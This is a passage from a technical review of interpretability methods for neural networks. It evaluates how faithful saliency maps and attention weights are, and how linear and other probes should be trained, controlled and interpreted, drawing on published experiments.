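Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the choice of images biases the test. An MNIST image contains only a digit. An untrained network may respond mainly to that digit, and the correct map for a trained network also highlights it, so similar maps from the two networks don't prove that the method ignores the model. They designed tasks in which the correct map should look different from an untrained network's map. In one, each image showed a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle. One network learned to name the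 digit and another to identify the added shape, both with 99% accuracy. In another task, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label.

Guided backpropagation passed the test on these tasks. Its maps highlighted the object that mattered and differed from those of a random network. Yona and Greenfeld support this with example maps, a kind of visual evidence that Adebayo and colleagues distrust, although here the designers knew the right answer. Yona and Greenfeld agree with Adebayo and colleagues that a useful map must depend on the model, but they conclude that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones, since both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation can pass it.

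Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a different flaw, in how the test measures change. One of its measures, the structural similarity index, compares two maps *A* and *B* patch by patch and includes the factor

(2σ_AB + *C*) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + *C*)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and *C* is a small constant. If both maps are random noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the whole factor. The test then registers the greatest possible change, and a method that outputs noise gets an excellent score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks do resemble noise, so part of their success may come from this.

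Binder and colleagues also argue that some maps should change little after randomisation. If the lower layers don't respond to part of an image, randomising the layers above them can't make the output depend on it. In networks with skip connections, which copy activations past a layer, randomising one layer may barely affect the output. When they randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, an image classifier with skip connections, its 1,000 class scores remained strongly correlated with the originals, so a faithful map should also stay much the same. Language models have skip connections too, which form the residual stream, so the objection should also apply to them.

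A separate test by Binder and colleagues gave the opposite ranking. They replaced the highest-scoring regions of 1,000 photographs with blurred copies and measured how far the classifier's confidence fell. Guided backpropagation, which fails the randomisation test, did much better than the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that blurring creates unnatural images, just as randomising creates unnatural models. They recommend using randomisation only as a yes-or-no check of whether a map depends on the model at all. Used this way, randomisation still counts against guided backpropagation on the images Adebayo and colleagues used, but it gives no reason to prefer one passing method to another.

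### The dispute over attention

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested attention weights, which many researchers had presented as explanations. The models were mostly bidirectional LSTMs, networks that read a text word by word in both directions, with a single attention layer on top. The tasks included classifying film reviews and medical records and answering questions.

"Attention is not Explanation" first tested whether attention ranks words in the same order as two other measures, the gradient and the effect of deleting each word. It measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. In LSTM models, average agreement with the gradient ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets. For film reviews, it was 0.37 with the LSTM and about 0.65 with a simple network that processes each word separately. The LSTM mixes information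 between words before attention operates, while the simple network does not.

Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights while keeping the rest of the network fixed. In one negative review, the model attended mainly to "waste". They found other weights that attended mainly to "was" and gave the same output, a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. Such alternatives existed for many inputs, but not all. In records of patients whom the model classified as diabetic, a few words seemed to determine the answer, and moving attention away from them changed it.

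Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but not the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. The model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network, so detaching the weights from those parameters removes the link that was supposed to make them explanatory. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation can be valid without being the only one.

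Wiegreffe and Pinter first forced the attention weights to be equal for every word. On two news datasets, this made almost no difference to accuracy (for example, an F1 score of 0.960 instead of 0.964). The model hardly needs attention on these tasks, so shuffling it shows little. They then trained whole models to match the original's predictions while attending to different words. This worked, but the attention patterns differed less from the originals than those found in Jain and Wallace's search.

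They then gave the attention weights to a simple classifier that looks at each word without its context, to see whether the weights contained useful information about the words. These are its F1 scores:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
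| Model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped another classifier on all four tasks, while the alternative weights did worse than equal weights on both sets of film reviews. Trained attention is therefore not arbitrary, but a weight could help that classifier without reflecting what the LSTM relied on. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves write that the existence of alternatives should worry anyone who wants attention to provide "one true, faithful interpretation".

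The two sides disagree more about what an explanation has to do than about the facts. If an explanation must be faithful and identify the words responsible for an output, both papers give reasons not to rely on attention weights alone. Their results also come from models with a single attention layer, unlike today's language models. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone who wants importance scores for input words would use attention when saliency methods are designed to provide them, but this argument is good only if those methods find the important words.

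### Planting the answer in advance

The most direct way to find out is to train a model that has to rely on particular words. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, added invented tokens to datasets of film reviews and online comments and made these tokens determine the label. They used three kinds of shortcut:

- **Single token:** one token means "negative" and another means "positive".
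- **Token in context:** the same tokens count only if a third token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens appear, and the one that comes first determines the label.

They trained LSTMs and BERT models on a mixture of ordinary and altered texts. On new texts with a shortcut, these models were right almost 100% of the time, while models trained without the shortcuts got 50%. The models must therefore have used the planted tokens, and a faithful map should put them at the top. The table gives the share of planted tokens that each method ranked there for short film reviews:

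| Method | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: order | LSTM: single | LSTM: context | LSTM: order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients (mask or unknown-word baseline) | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| LIME (3,000 masked versions) | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

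The gradient norm was nearly perfect for BERT, but for the LSTM it found only half the tokens of the two-token shortcuts. Gradient × input did well on the LSTM but badly on BERT. Success on an easy shortcut didn't guarantee success on a harder one. Seemingly technical settings, such as the baseline for integrated gradients, also had large effects. For single-token shortcuts in long reviews, integrated gradients on BERT found 99% of the shortcut tokens when the baseline was a mask token, 59% when it was zeros and 28% when it was padding. Using 1,000 steps instead of 100 made little difference, so a better approximation of the integral would not have fixed this.

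These results show that saliency maps sometimes work, but that even a perfect map can reveal little. When the label depends on the order of two tokens, the best possible map highlights the same two tokens whether the label is positive or negative, and the user still has to work out that their order matters. Bastings and colleagues acknowledge that a map doesn't show the model's logic or how its inputs interact.

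Casper and colleagues (2023) did a similar test with images in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They trained a classifier to respond to 12 planted triggers, then tried 16 attribution methods on images that contained them. The methods often failed to identify the triggers, even though the test was easier than real use, where someone looking for an unknown trigger wouldn't already have images containing it.

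Ding and Koehn tested saliency maps on language models, using grammar to determine the expected answer. They used two recurrent networks, an LSTM and a QRNN, and a 16-layer transformer. To isolate grammatical number from everything else that affects the next word, they replaced each model's last layer with a small classifier that predicts only "singular" or "plural". In a typical fragment, "the consultant that loves the parents", the correct prediction is "singular", to match "consultant", and "parents" is an attractor, a noun of the wrong number. If the model predicted correctly, the map passed when the highest-scoring noun of the correct number scored above the highest-scoring attractor. If the model predicted incorrectly, the map passed when the attractor scored higher.

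| Pass rate on these fragments | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 30% | 72% |
| SmoothGrad | 95% | 90% |
| Integrated gradients | 89% | 85% |

Random scores would pass half the time, and the simplest method passed less often than that on the LSTM. On natural newspaper sentences, the transformer's pass rates were 55%, 84% and 73%.

A pass means a map agrees with what a grammarian would expect, which makes it plausible but not necessarily faithful. In one sentence, beginning "The fact that this happened two years ago and there was a recovery", the model correctly predicted a singular verb, but all three methods gave the highest score to a singular noun that was not the subject. Any noun of the right number counts as a pass, so the test can't distinguish a model that uses the subject from one that uses "recovery". It also doesn't show whether the maps were wrong or the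 model used the wrong noun.

Ding and Koehn therefore added two tests of consistency. In the first, they replaced nouns with others of the same kind, such as "nun" with "woman", and measured how similar the scores were. For the transformer, the correlation was between 0.60 and 0.78 with SmoothGrad and about 0.5 with integrated gradients. In the second, they trained a four-layer transformer to imitate the large one and compared the two models' maps. The correlations were between 0.57 and 0.69 with SmoothGrad and between 0.22 and 0.45 with integrated gradients. But models that give the same answers can follow different procedures, as the Clock and Pizza networks do, so a low correlation in the second test could mean that the maps are correct and the smaller model works differently. More plausible methods were not always more consistent, so it makes sense to measure plausibility and consistency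 separately.

### When methods disagree

Different saliency methods often produce different maps for the same prompt. Bastings and colleagues show a film review in which the word "eastwood" scores highest under the gradient norm, lowest under gradient × input and LIME, and in the middle under integrated gradients. A developer who suspected that the model had linked the actor's name to good reviews could find a map to support or contradict that suspicion.

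In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna and colleagues (2022) compared six explanation methods on four datasets and found that the methods often disagreed about which features mattered most. They also asked data scientists how they handle such disagreements, and found that many use ad hoc rules to choose a method. A user can then choose a map because it seems to show what they already believed.

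Saliency methods measure different things, so disagreement between them doesn't prove that any particular one is wrong. Methods that agree may still be unfaithful to the model, as the sentence about the recovery illustrates.

Some of the conflict is unavoidable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are strongly correlated. The proof, which has been verified with the proof checker Lean, relies on the existence of equally good models that depend on different features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that, for very simple functions, a single group of correlated features is enough to make accurate scores for individual features impossible. It proposes giving the whole group one score instead. In language, neighbouring words are usually correlated, so scoring phrases or sentences may be safer than scoring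 tokens.

### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its feature scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on a baseline, averaged if there are several baselines. It is linear if, whenever a model only adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the score it would have if its function were the entire model. SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients for reasonably smooth models.

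The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the output behaves when one feature moves a little way from its current value. The output might rise, fall or stay the same. There are two assumptions:

1. The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the range the user is asking about.
2. The set of possible models is rich enough to include functions with any behaviour of interest inside that range and straight-line pieces outside it. Moderately large ReLU networks meet this condition.

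Given these assumptions, take any two behaviours that the user wants to tell apart, such as rising and falling. Let the specificity of a decision rule be its worst-case chance of being right when the first behaviour is true, and its sensitivity the same for the second. For every rule that uses only the scores,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip achieves 0.5 and 0.5, and no such rule can improve on it.

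One feature is enough to see why. Suppose its current value is 2, the baseline is 0, and the user asks about the range from 1.5 to 2.5. With a single feature, completeness fixes the score at *f*(2) − *f*(0). Here are two models made of straight lines:

| | *f*(0) | *f*(1.5) | *f*(2) | *f*(2.5) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Model B | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

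Increasing the feature raises the output of A and lowers the output of B, yet both get a score of 1. The score can also change while the function stays the same near the input. We could leave A unchanged between 1.5 and 2.5 and move *f*(0) to 1, which would make the score 0, or to −4, which would make it 5. The score depends on how the model behaves at the baseline, far from the inputs we are asking about. For a model with many features, Bilodeau and colleagues add up functions like these, and linearity ensures that the other features don't affect the score.

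This is a worst-case result, and saliency methods might work better on trained networks than on the ones in the proof. So Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They used each method to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME often did better on the tabular data, but on images all the methods were close to guessing.

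The theorem leaves several things possible. All these methods are correct for a linear model, and the gradient reliably answers questions about sufficiently small changes. The user can also skip the map and query the model directly. To find out whether a feature matters within some range, one can try *n* random values and see whether the output ever changes by more than a threshold ε. If the output can change by at most *L* per unit and the range has radius δ, the chance of detecting a feature that matters is

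1 − (1 − 2ε/(*L*δ))ⁿ

With ε = 0.01, *L* = 1 and δ = 0.05, five queries give a 92% chance. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 for ten features.

Applying the theorem to language needs some care because words do not vary continuously, though Bilodeau and colleagues expect the proof to extend to discrete features with more than a few values. Questions about text are often about one specific replacement, such as changing "keys" to "key". If the baseline is "The key to the cabinet", the score of "keys" measures the effect of that replacement exactly. This is consistent with the theorem because the user is asking about the baseline itself, but running the model on both phrases would give the same number. Problems arise when someone uses a score computed against zeros or padding to predict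 what would happen if "keys" became "doors".

### Evaluations on current language models

Recent evaluations mostly remove or mask the tokens with the highest scores and measure how much worse the model's answer gets. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) did this for Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models on questions that take several steps to answer. It compared ordinary maps, which link the answer directly to the prompt, with a method called CAGE that also traces influence through the text the model has already written. In tests of the 8-billion-parameter models on two datasets, CAGE won all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average. On mathematics problems, the average gain was 16%. These results suggest that maps that ignore the intermediate text do measurably worse for long answers. They don't show how accurate CAGE's maps are, because the tests had no known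 correct map to compare them with.

The tests themselves can be flawed. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) examines a popular test that partially hides tokens, by amounts that depend on their scores. A method that gives high scores to everything retains more of the text than one that gives most tokens low scores, so the comparison is unfair. The proposed correction makes every method retain the same expected amount of information. Even after this correction, some methods are good at finding a small set of tokens that is enough for the answer, and others at finding everything that contributes to it.

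Information a model retains from training also limits deletion tests. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026), removing the selected sentences had a limited effect for every method. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that researchers use several non-equivalent definitions of faithfulness. One requires only completeness, which integrated gradients satisfies by construction.

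*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes a stricter definition with two conditions. The scores must predict the effects of a stated set of changes to the input, and the model's training must have included inputs changed in that way. By this definition, gradient methods meet the first condition only for tiny changes, and masking methods fail the second unless the model saw masked text in training. This suggests changing how developers train models, which doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing model.

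The older findings largely hold up. Results still vary with the method and the test, and gradients still predict the effects of large changes poorly. The exact rankings are less likely to hold for newer models. Ding and Koehn found that changing the number of layers could affect the quality of a model's maps in no clear pattern, so a success on BERT in 2021 is weak evidence about a much larger model today.

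### From input scores to internal claims

A saliency map can support a claim about roughly how much replacing one token with another changes a particular output of a given model on a given prompt. An occlusion score measures this change directly, while a gradient-based score predicts it, and researchers can easily check the prediction by making the replacement. These causal claims can be valuable. If a model that screens job applications changes its recommendation when one word reveals the applicant's sex, its developers have found a problem without knowing anything about its neurons.

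A saliency map only describes how a model's output depends on its input. In "The keys to the cabinet", a high score for "keys" doesn't show that the model represents grammatical number, since the score could be high whether the model matches the verb to the first noun or to the subject. It also doesn't reveal whether the information is stored in one direction or many, which attention head moves it to "cabinet", or what the later layers do with it. A low score for "cabinet" doesn't show that the model lacks information about that word, because the activations may encode that it is singular even if this has no effect on the verb.

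Researchers can use the same formulas to score features inside the network instead of tokens. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) did this for 116 features from a sparse autoencoder and compared the scores with the effect of steering each feature. The correlation between a feature's score and the size of its effect was only 0.26 to 0.28. Scores from SHAP and integrated gradients did not reliably predict whether a feature would push the output up or down. In the linear version of the experiment, the weights of a simple probe predicted the direction better, with a correlation of 0.41.

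## How a probe is trained, and what its accuracy means

A saliency map can't show whether the activations at "cabinet" encode the grammatical number of "keys". Researchers can test this by training a probe on those activations.

### Training a probe

In the running example, the steps are:

1. Choose a property. Here it is whether the subject of the coming verb is singular or plural.
2. Collect fragments and label them. Many should contain an attractor, since otherwise the classifier could get every label right from the number of the nearest noun.
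3. Run the model on each fragment and record the activations at one layer and one position. The usual choice is the last token, because information from the whole fragment can reach it.
4. Fit a classifier that predicts the label from these activations.
5. Test it on new fragments, preferably with new nouns, so that it can't succeed by memorising that "keys" is plural.

The most common classifier is logistic regression, also known as a linear probe. For an activation vector *h*, it computes

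*p*(plural) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*z*)

Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* until the correct labels get high probabilities, usually with a penalty on large weights. A simpler method takes the average activation for each class and subtracts one from the other:

*θ* = *μ*(plural) − *μ*(singular)

This is the difference-of-means direction. An activation counts as plural if it lies far enough along *θ*.

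Suppose activations had only two coordinates, and the last word of four training fragments gave these values:

| Fragment | Activation | Difference-of-means score | Logistic probe, *p*(plural) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet | (2, 0) | −2 | 0.95 |
| The keys to the cabinet in the hall | (6, 4) | 6 | 0.95 |
| The key to the cabinet | (0, 0) | −6 | 0.05 |
| The key to the cabinet in the hall | (4, 4) | 2 | 0.05 |

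The plural activations average (4, 2) and the singular ones (2, 2), so their difference is *θ* = (2, 0). With the threshold halfway between the averages, the score is *θ* · (*h* − (3, 2)), and a positive score means "plural". This misclassifies two of the four fragments because the first coordinate also grows with the length of the fragment. Logistic regression can correct for length by using the second coordinate, which depends only on length. With *w* = (3, −3) and *b* = −3, it classifies all four correctly. If the held-out fragment "The doors of the house" has the activation (3, 1.2), the sum is 9 − 3.6 − 3 = 2.4, and the probability of "plural" is 0.92.

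In this example, making the subject plural moves the activation by (2, 0), which is *θ*, while *w* points along (1, −1). The weights that best separate two classes can differ from the direction in which the model stores the property. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) describes a variant of difference of means that multiplies *θ* by the inverse of the covariance matrix. This gives less weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot for other reasons.

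More complex probes can detect patterns that no weighted sum captures. An MLP probe puts one or more hidden layers between the activations and the label. An attention probe uses every position in the text. One learned vector sets the weight of each position, and another scores the activation there.

Probes can work with very little data. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained spam detectors on the activations of Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google, using one to ten spam emails. They measured AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random spam email above a random ordinary one. Training on many ordinary emails, instead of only as many as there were spam emails, raised the AUC of the five best probes by 0.045 on average.

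### Control tasks and untrained networks

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it might learn the task instead of detecting something the model has computed. A probe can usually identify the current word easily from the activations, and a large probe can then memorise which label goes with which word.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an older language model built from LSTMs, using 45 tags such as "singular noun". For the control task, they gave every word a random tag that stayed the same in all sentences, so "cabinet" might always be tagged as an adverb. Nothing in ELMo's training relates to these tags, so a probe can only predict them by identifying each word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity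 as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real tags, but it was far better at learning meaningless ones, and even the linear probe memorised many of these. Dropout, the most popular way to regularise probes, did not reliably make them more selective, but shrinking the hidden layer did.

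Another baseline is a network that has learned nothing about context. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word embeddings but fed them through an LSTM with random weights. A linear probe on this network predicted the real tags with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 96.6% on ELMo's second layer. The 96.6% accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the second layer learned anything about parts of speech in training. Selectivity differed more, at 20.6 for the random LSTM and 31.4 for ELMo's second layer, which suggests that probes on the second layer rely less on word identity.

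Accuracy on a control task is supposed to depend only on the probe, but these figures imply that the same linear probe predicted random tags with 71.2% accuracy on ELMo's first layer, 65.2% on its second and 75.7% on the untrained network. Selectivity therefore partly measures how easily the activations reveal the word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered this problem with a prompt-based probing method, which reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags. That would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although a different test had ranked it as the most selective.

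High selectivity also doesn't rule out that a probe has picked up a related property instead of the target. A probe that picks up the grammatical number of the first noun can be just as accurate and selective as one that picks up the number of the subject, unless the data include fragments such as "the toys that the boy", where the two differ. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, therefore goes too far in taking high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

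The right control depends on which shortcut the probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on activations from a model's written reasoning to predict whether patching an activation into another run will recover the answer. Patching succeeds more often at early positions than at late ones, so a probe could do well by detecting the position alone. One of the controls therefore shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

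### Description length

A probe's accuracy doesn't measure how difficult it was to learn to predict the labels from the activations. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes a score that includes this difficulty. The score is the number of bits one person needs to send all the labels to another, when both have the activations but only the sender has the labels.

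A label to which a shared probe assigns probability *p* costs −log₂ *p* bits, so a confident, correct probe makes the message short. But the receiver doesn't have the trained probe at the start. In the version called online coding, the sender transmits a small first block of labels without a probe. Both people then train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. The total is

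*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ(labels in block *i* + 1, given their activations)

where *K* is the number of possible labels, *t*₁ is the size of the first block and *p*ᵢ is the probe trained on blocks 1 to *i*.

If there are 1,000 fragments, each with one of two possible labels, the message takes 1,000 bits without a probe. If 100 examples are enough to train a probe that gives the right label a probability of 0.95, the first 100 labels need 100 bits and the other 900 need about 67, or about 167 in total. If the probe is useless until it has seen 500 examples and equally good afterwards, the total is about 537 bits. The two probes end up with the same accuracy, but the first learned from a much clearer pattern in the activations.

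Voita and Titov applied this to the same ELMo tags and the same kind of control task, using an MLP with two hidden layers:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy: real tags | Accuracy: random tags | Kilobits: real tags | Kilobits: random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At the embedding layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, yet the random tags took far more bits to encode. Voita and Titov repeated the comparison at that layer with ten probe sizes. Accuracy was higher on the random tags for eight of them, but description length was shorter for the real tags every time. Description length also separated a trained ELMo from one with random weights above the embeddings. In a part-of-speech test on other data, probes on the first layers of these two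 models had similar accuracy (97.8% for the trained model and 95.7% for the untrained one), but the description lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits.

Another version of the method includes the probe's weights in the code length and removes neurons that add more to that length than they save. At ELMo's first layer, this left 55 and 35 neurons in the two hidden layers of the probe for real tags, compared with 272 and 260 for random tags. The two versions agreed closely, so a researcher can use the simpler one, online coding, which only requires training an ordinary probe several times.

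### The information was already in the sentence

A common description of probing is that it measures how much information the activations contain about a property. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, take this literally and arrive at an awkward result. The standard measure is mutual information,

*I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*)

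where *H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about property *T* before one sees the representation *R*, and *H*(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If half of all subjects are plural, *H*(*T*) is one bit. A probe that always gives the right answer with full confidence brings the remaining uncertainty to zero.

A model computes its activations from the sentence alone, and by a theorem called the data-processing inequality, no computation can add information about *T* that its input lacks. In principle the activations also lose nothing. If every sentence produces slightly different vectors, which Pimentel and colleagues consider a mild assumption when one ignores rounding, someone could work back from the vectors to the sentence. Hence

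*I*(*T*; activations) = *I*(*T*; sentence)

The fragment "The keys to the cabinet" already determines that its subject is plural, so the activations contain that information too. In the same sense, the information is also in the activations of an untrained network that gives different sentences different vectors, and in an encrypted copy of the fragment.

Pimentel and colleagues also reject the usual preference for simple probes. Any probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe gives a tighter one, so the most accurate probe available gives the best estimate. They see no reason to penalise memorisation, because knowing a language includes knowing its words. In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, the MLP often mistook singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", for plurals. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP combined clues that the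 model keeps separate. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the MLP made fewer errors overall and is therefore less likely to mislead.

Their own experiments compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. For English parts of speech, the initial uncertainty was 3.61 bits. BERT reduced this to 0.23 bits and fastText to 0.39, so context added 0.16 bits of information. BERT did better in only five of the eleven languages. It did slightly worse in the other six, which would be impossible with perfect probes and shows how much the estimates depend on limited training data. In labelling grammatical relations between words, BERT did better in every language, but by at most 12%.

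Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should study how easily information can be extracted, but they don't define ease of extraction. Description length is one definition, and whether a linear probe can extract the information is a rougher one. Linear extraction matters because later parts of the network start by multiplying activations by matrices, so they can readily use a property that a weighted sum can extract. A simple probe with high accuracy and suitable controls therefore supports the claim that the activations contain a property in an accessible form, whereas the claim that they merely contain it is almost uninformative.

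### Encoded without being needed

Accessible information may still be irrelevant to the model's task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both sentences had a singular subject. The subject's number could not help with this task because it never varied. They then probed the networks for the subject's number, using test sentences with new nouns.

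One LSTM network predicted subject number with 78.8% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The same kind of network trained on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs, with both singular and plural subjects, reached 79.5%. Results for tense and object number were similar.

Much of this information came from the networks' word embeddings, which had been pretrained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random embeddings and trained on the full dataset, accuracy on subject number fell from 76.5% to 67.7%. But the restricted training still made no difference. With random embeddings, the network that had seen only singular subjects reached 69.1%, and its counterpart reached 68.5%.

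Only the number of the subject was constant in this design, so the number of other nouns may have been useful, and a network that learned to mark plural nouns in general would also mark plural subjects. A second experiment by Ravichander and colleagues avoids this problem. Networks had to decide whether two strings made of the letters *a* and *b* began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a *c* at a random place in a random half of the strings. The *c* was noise, yet a probe could detect it from the activations with accuracy well above chance. Networks with fewer units encoded it less, which suggests that spare capacity makes it easier to encode irrelevant information.

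A language model is trained to predict every kind of text, and information about grammatical number helps it predict some of that text. But the grammatical number a probe finds at "cabinet" may not contribute to the model's choice of "are". To find out whether it does, researchers have to edit grammatical number in the activations and see whether the output changes.

### When a probe fails

Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a negative result can be more meaningful than a positive one. But a probe can also fail for many reasons unrelated to the model. The researcher may have chosen the wrong layer or position, trained the probe on too few examples, or used bad labels. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) asked three large language models to recheck a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and the majority vote contradicted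 25% of its labels. A perfect probe for grammaticality would be marked wrong on those sentences.

The probe may also have the wrong form. Suppose plural subjects give the activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and singular subjects give (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both classes average (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero, and no straight line puts more than three of the four points on the correct side. But the product of the two coordinates is 1 for every plural subject and −1 for every singular one, so a probe that used this product would classify all four points correctly.

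Linear probes can fail even when the model adds one fixed direction for each concept. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, consider a model that stores more concepts than its activations have dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. The directions then overlap, so a weighted sum that extracts one concept also picks up traces of others. They estimate that recovering a million concepts, with 100 active at once, would take about 920 dimensions with a nonlinear method and about 20,000 with a linear one. A typical model has around 4,096, which is enough only for the nonlinear method. These figures are rough because the unknown constants in the formulas were set to one, and a model might well have a direction that overlaps little with the others for something as common as grammatical number. Still, a linear probe's failure shows only that this kind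 of probe, with this training data, could not extract the property from those activations.

### Probes on sparse autoencoder features

If overlapping directions are the problem, it might help to untangle them before training the probe. Sparse autoencoders are meant to do this. Kantamneni and colleagues tested them on 113 yes-or-no properties, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. For each property, they did the following:

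1. They recorded the activations of Gemma 2 9B at the last token and converted them into feature values with a sparse autoencoder.
2. They kept the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between the two classes.
3. They fitted a logistic probe to those features.
4. They compared it with five kinds of classifier trained directly on the activations, including logistic regression and an MLP.

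They expected the features to help most with difficult data, because features that match human concepts should give a probe a head start. They tested this by checking whether someone who picks the best method on validation data would do better with feature probes among the options. Adding feature probes made the final results slightly worse when data was plentiful, and brought no meaningful improvement when examples were few or classes were unbalanced. When some training labels were wrong, a feature probe did no better than logistic regression.

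Feature probes often did worse than plain probes when the test data differed from the training data. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64 because it did not respond to the French phrase.

The choice of baseline may explain part of the advantage that earlier work reported for feature probes. When both kinds of probe used only the last token, the feature probe won 2.2% of the time. It won 19.6% of the time when it could also use each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, while the plain probe still had only the last token. When the plain probes could also use the whole text, through an attention probe, the feature probe won 8.7% of the time. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, warns against explaining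 all the conflicting results this way, because the studies also differ in how they select features and which classifiers they use.

Nobody knows the true features of real models, so *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations built from known features. Logistic probes detected these features with an average F1 score of 0.974, while the best sparse autoencoder reached about 0.88. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the probes learned from correct labels and the autoencoder had none. Barin-Pacela and colleagues attribute the failure of sparse autoencoders on their own artificial data to the dictionary, whose learned directions were often substantially wrong. Replacing the autoencoder's quick estimate of which features are active with a careful search for each input did not eliminate the gap.

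Plain probes are therefore the better default for detecting a property that a researcher can already label. But people can look up what else activates a feature, which can reveal what a probe has learned. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts, Kantamneni and colleagues found a single feature that separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human texts more often ended in a space. A plain probe had the same flaw, which they found when they ran it on 2.8 million tokens of other text and it responded most strongly to punctuation.

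## Whether the model uses what a probe finds

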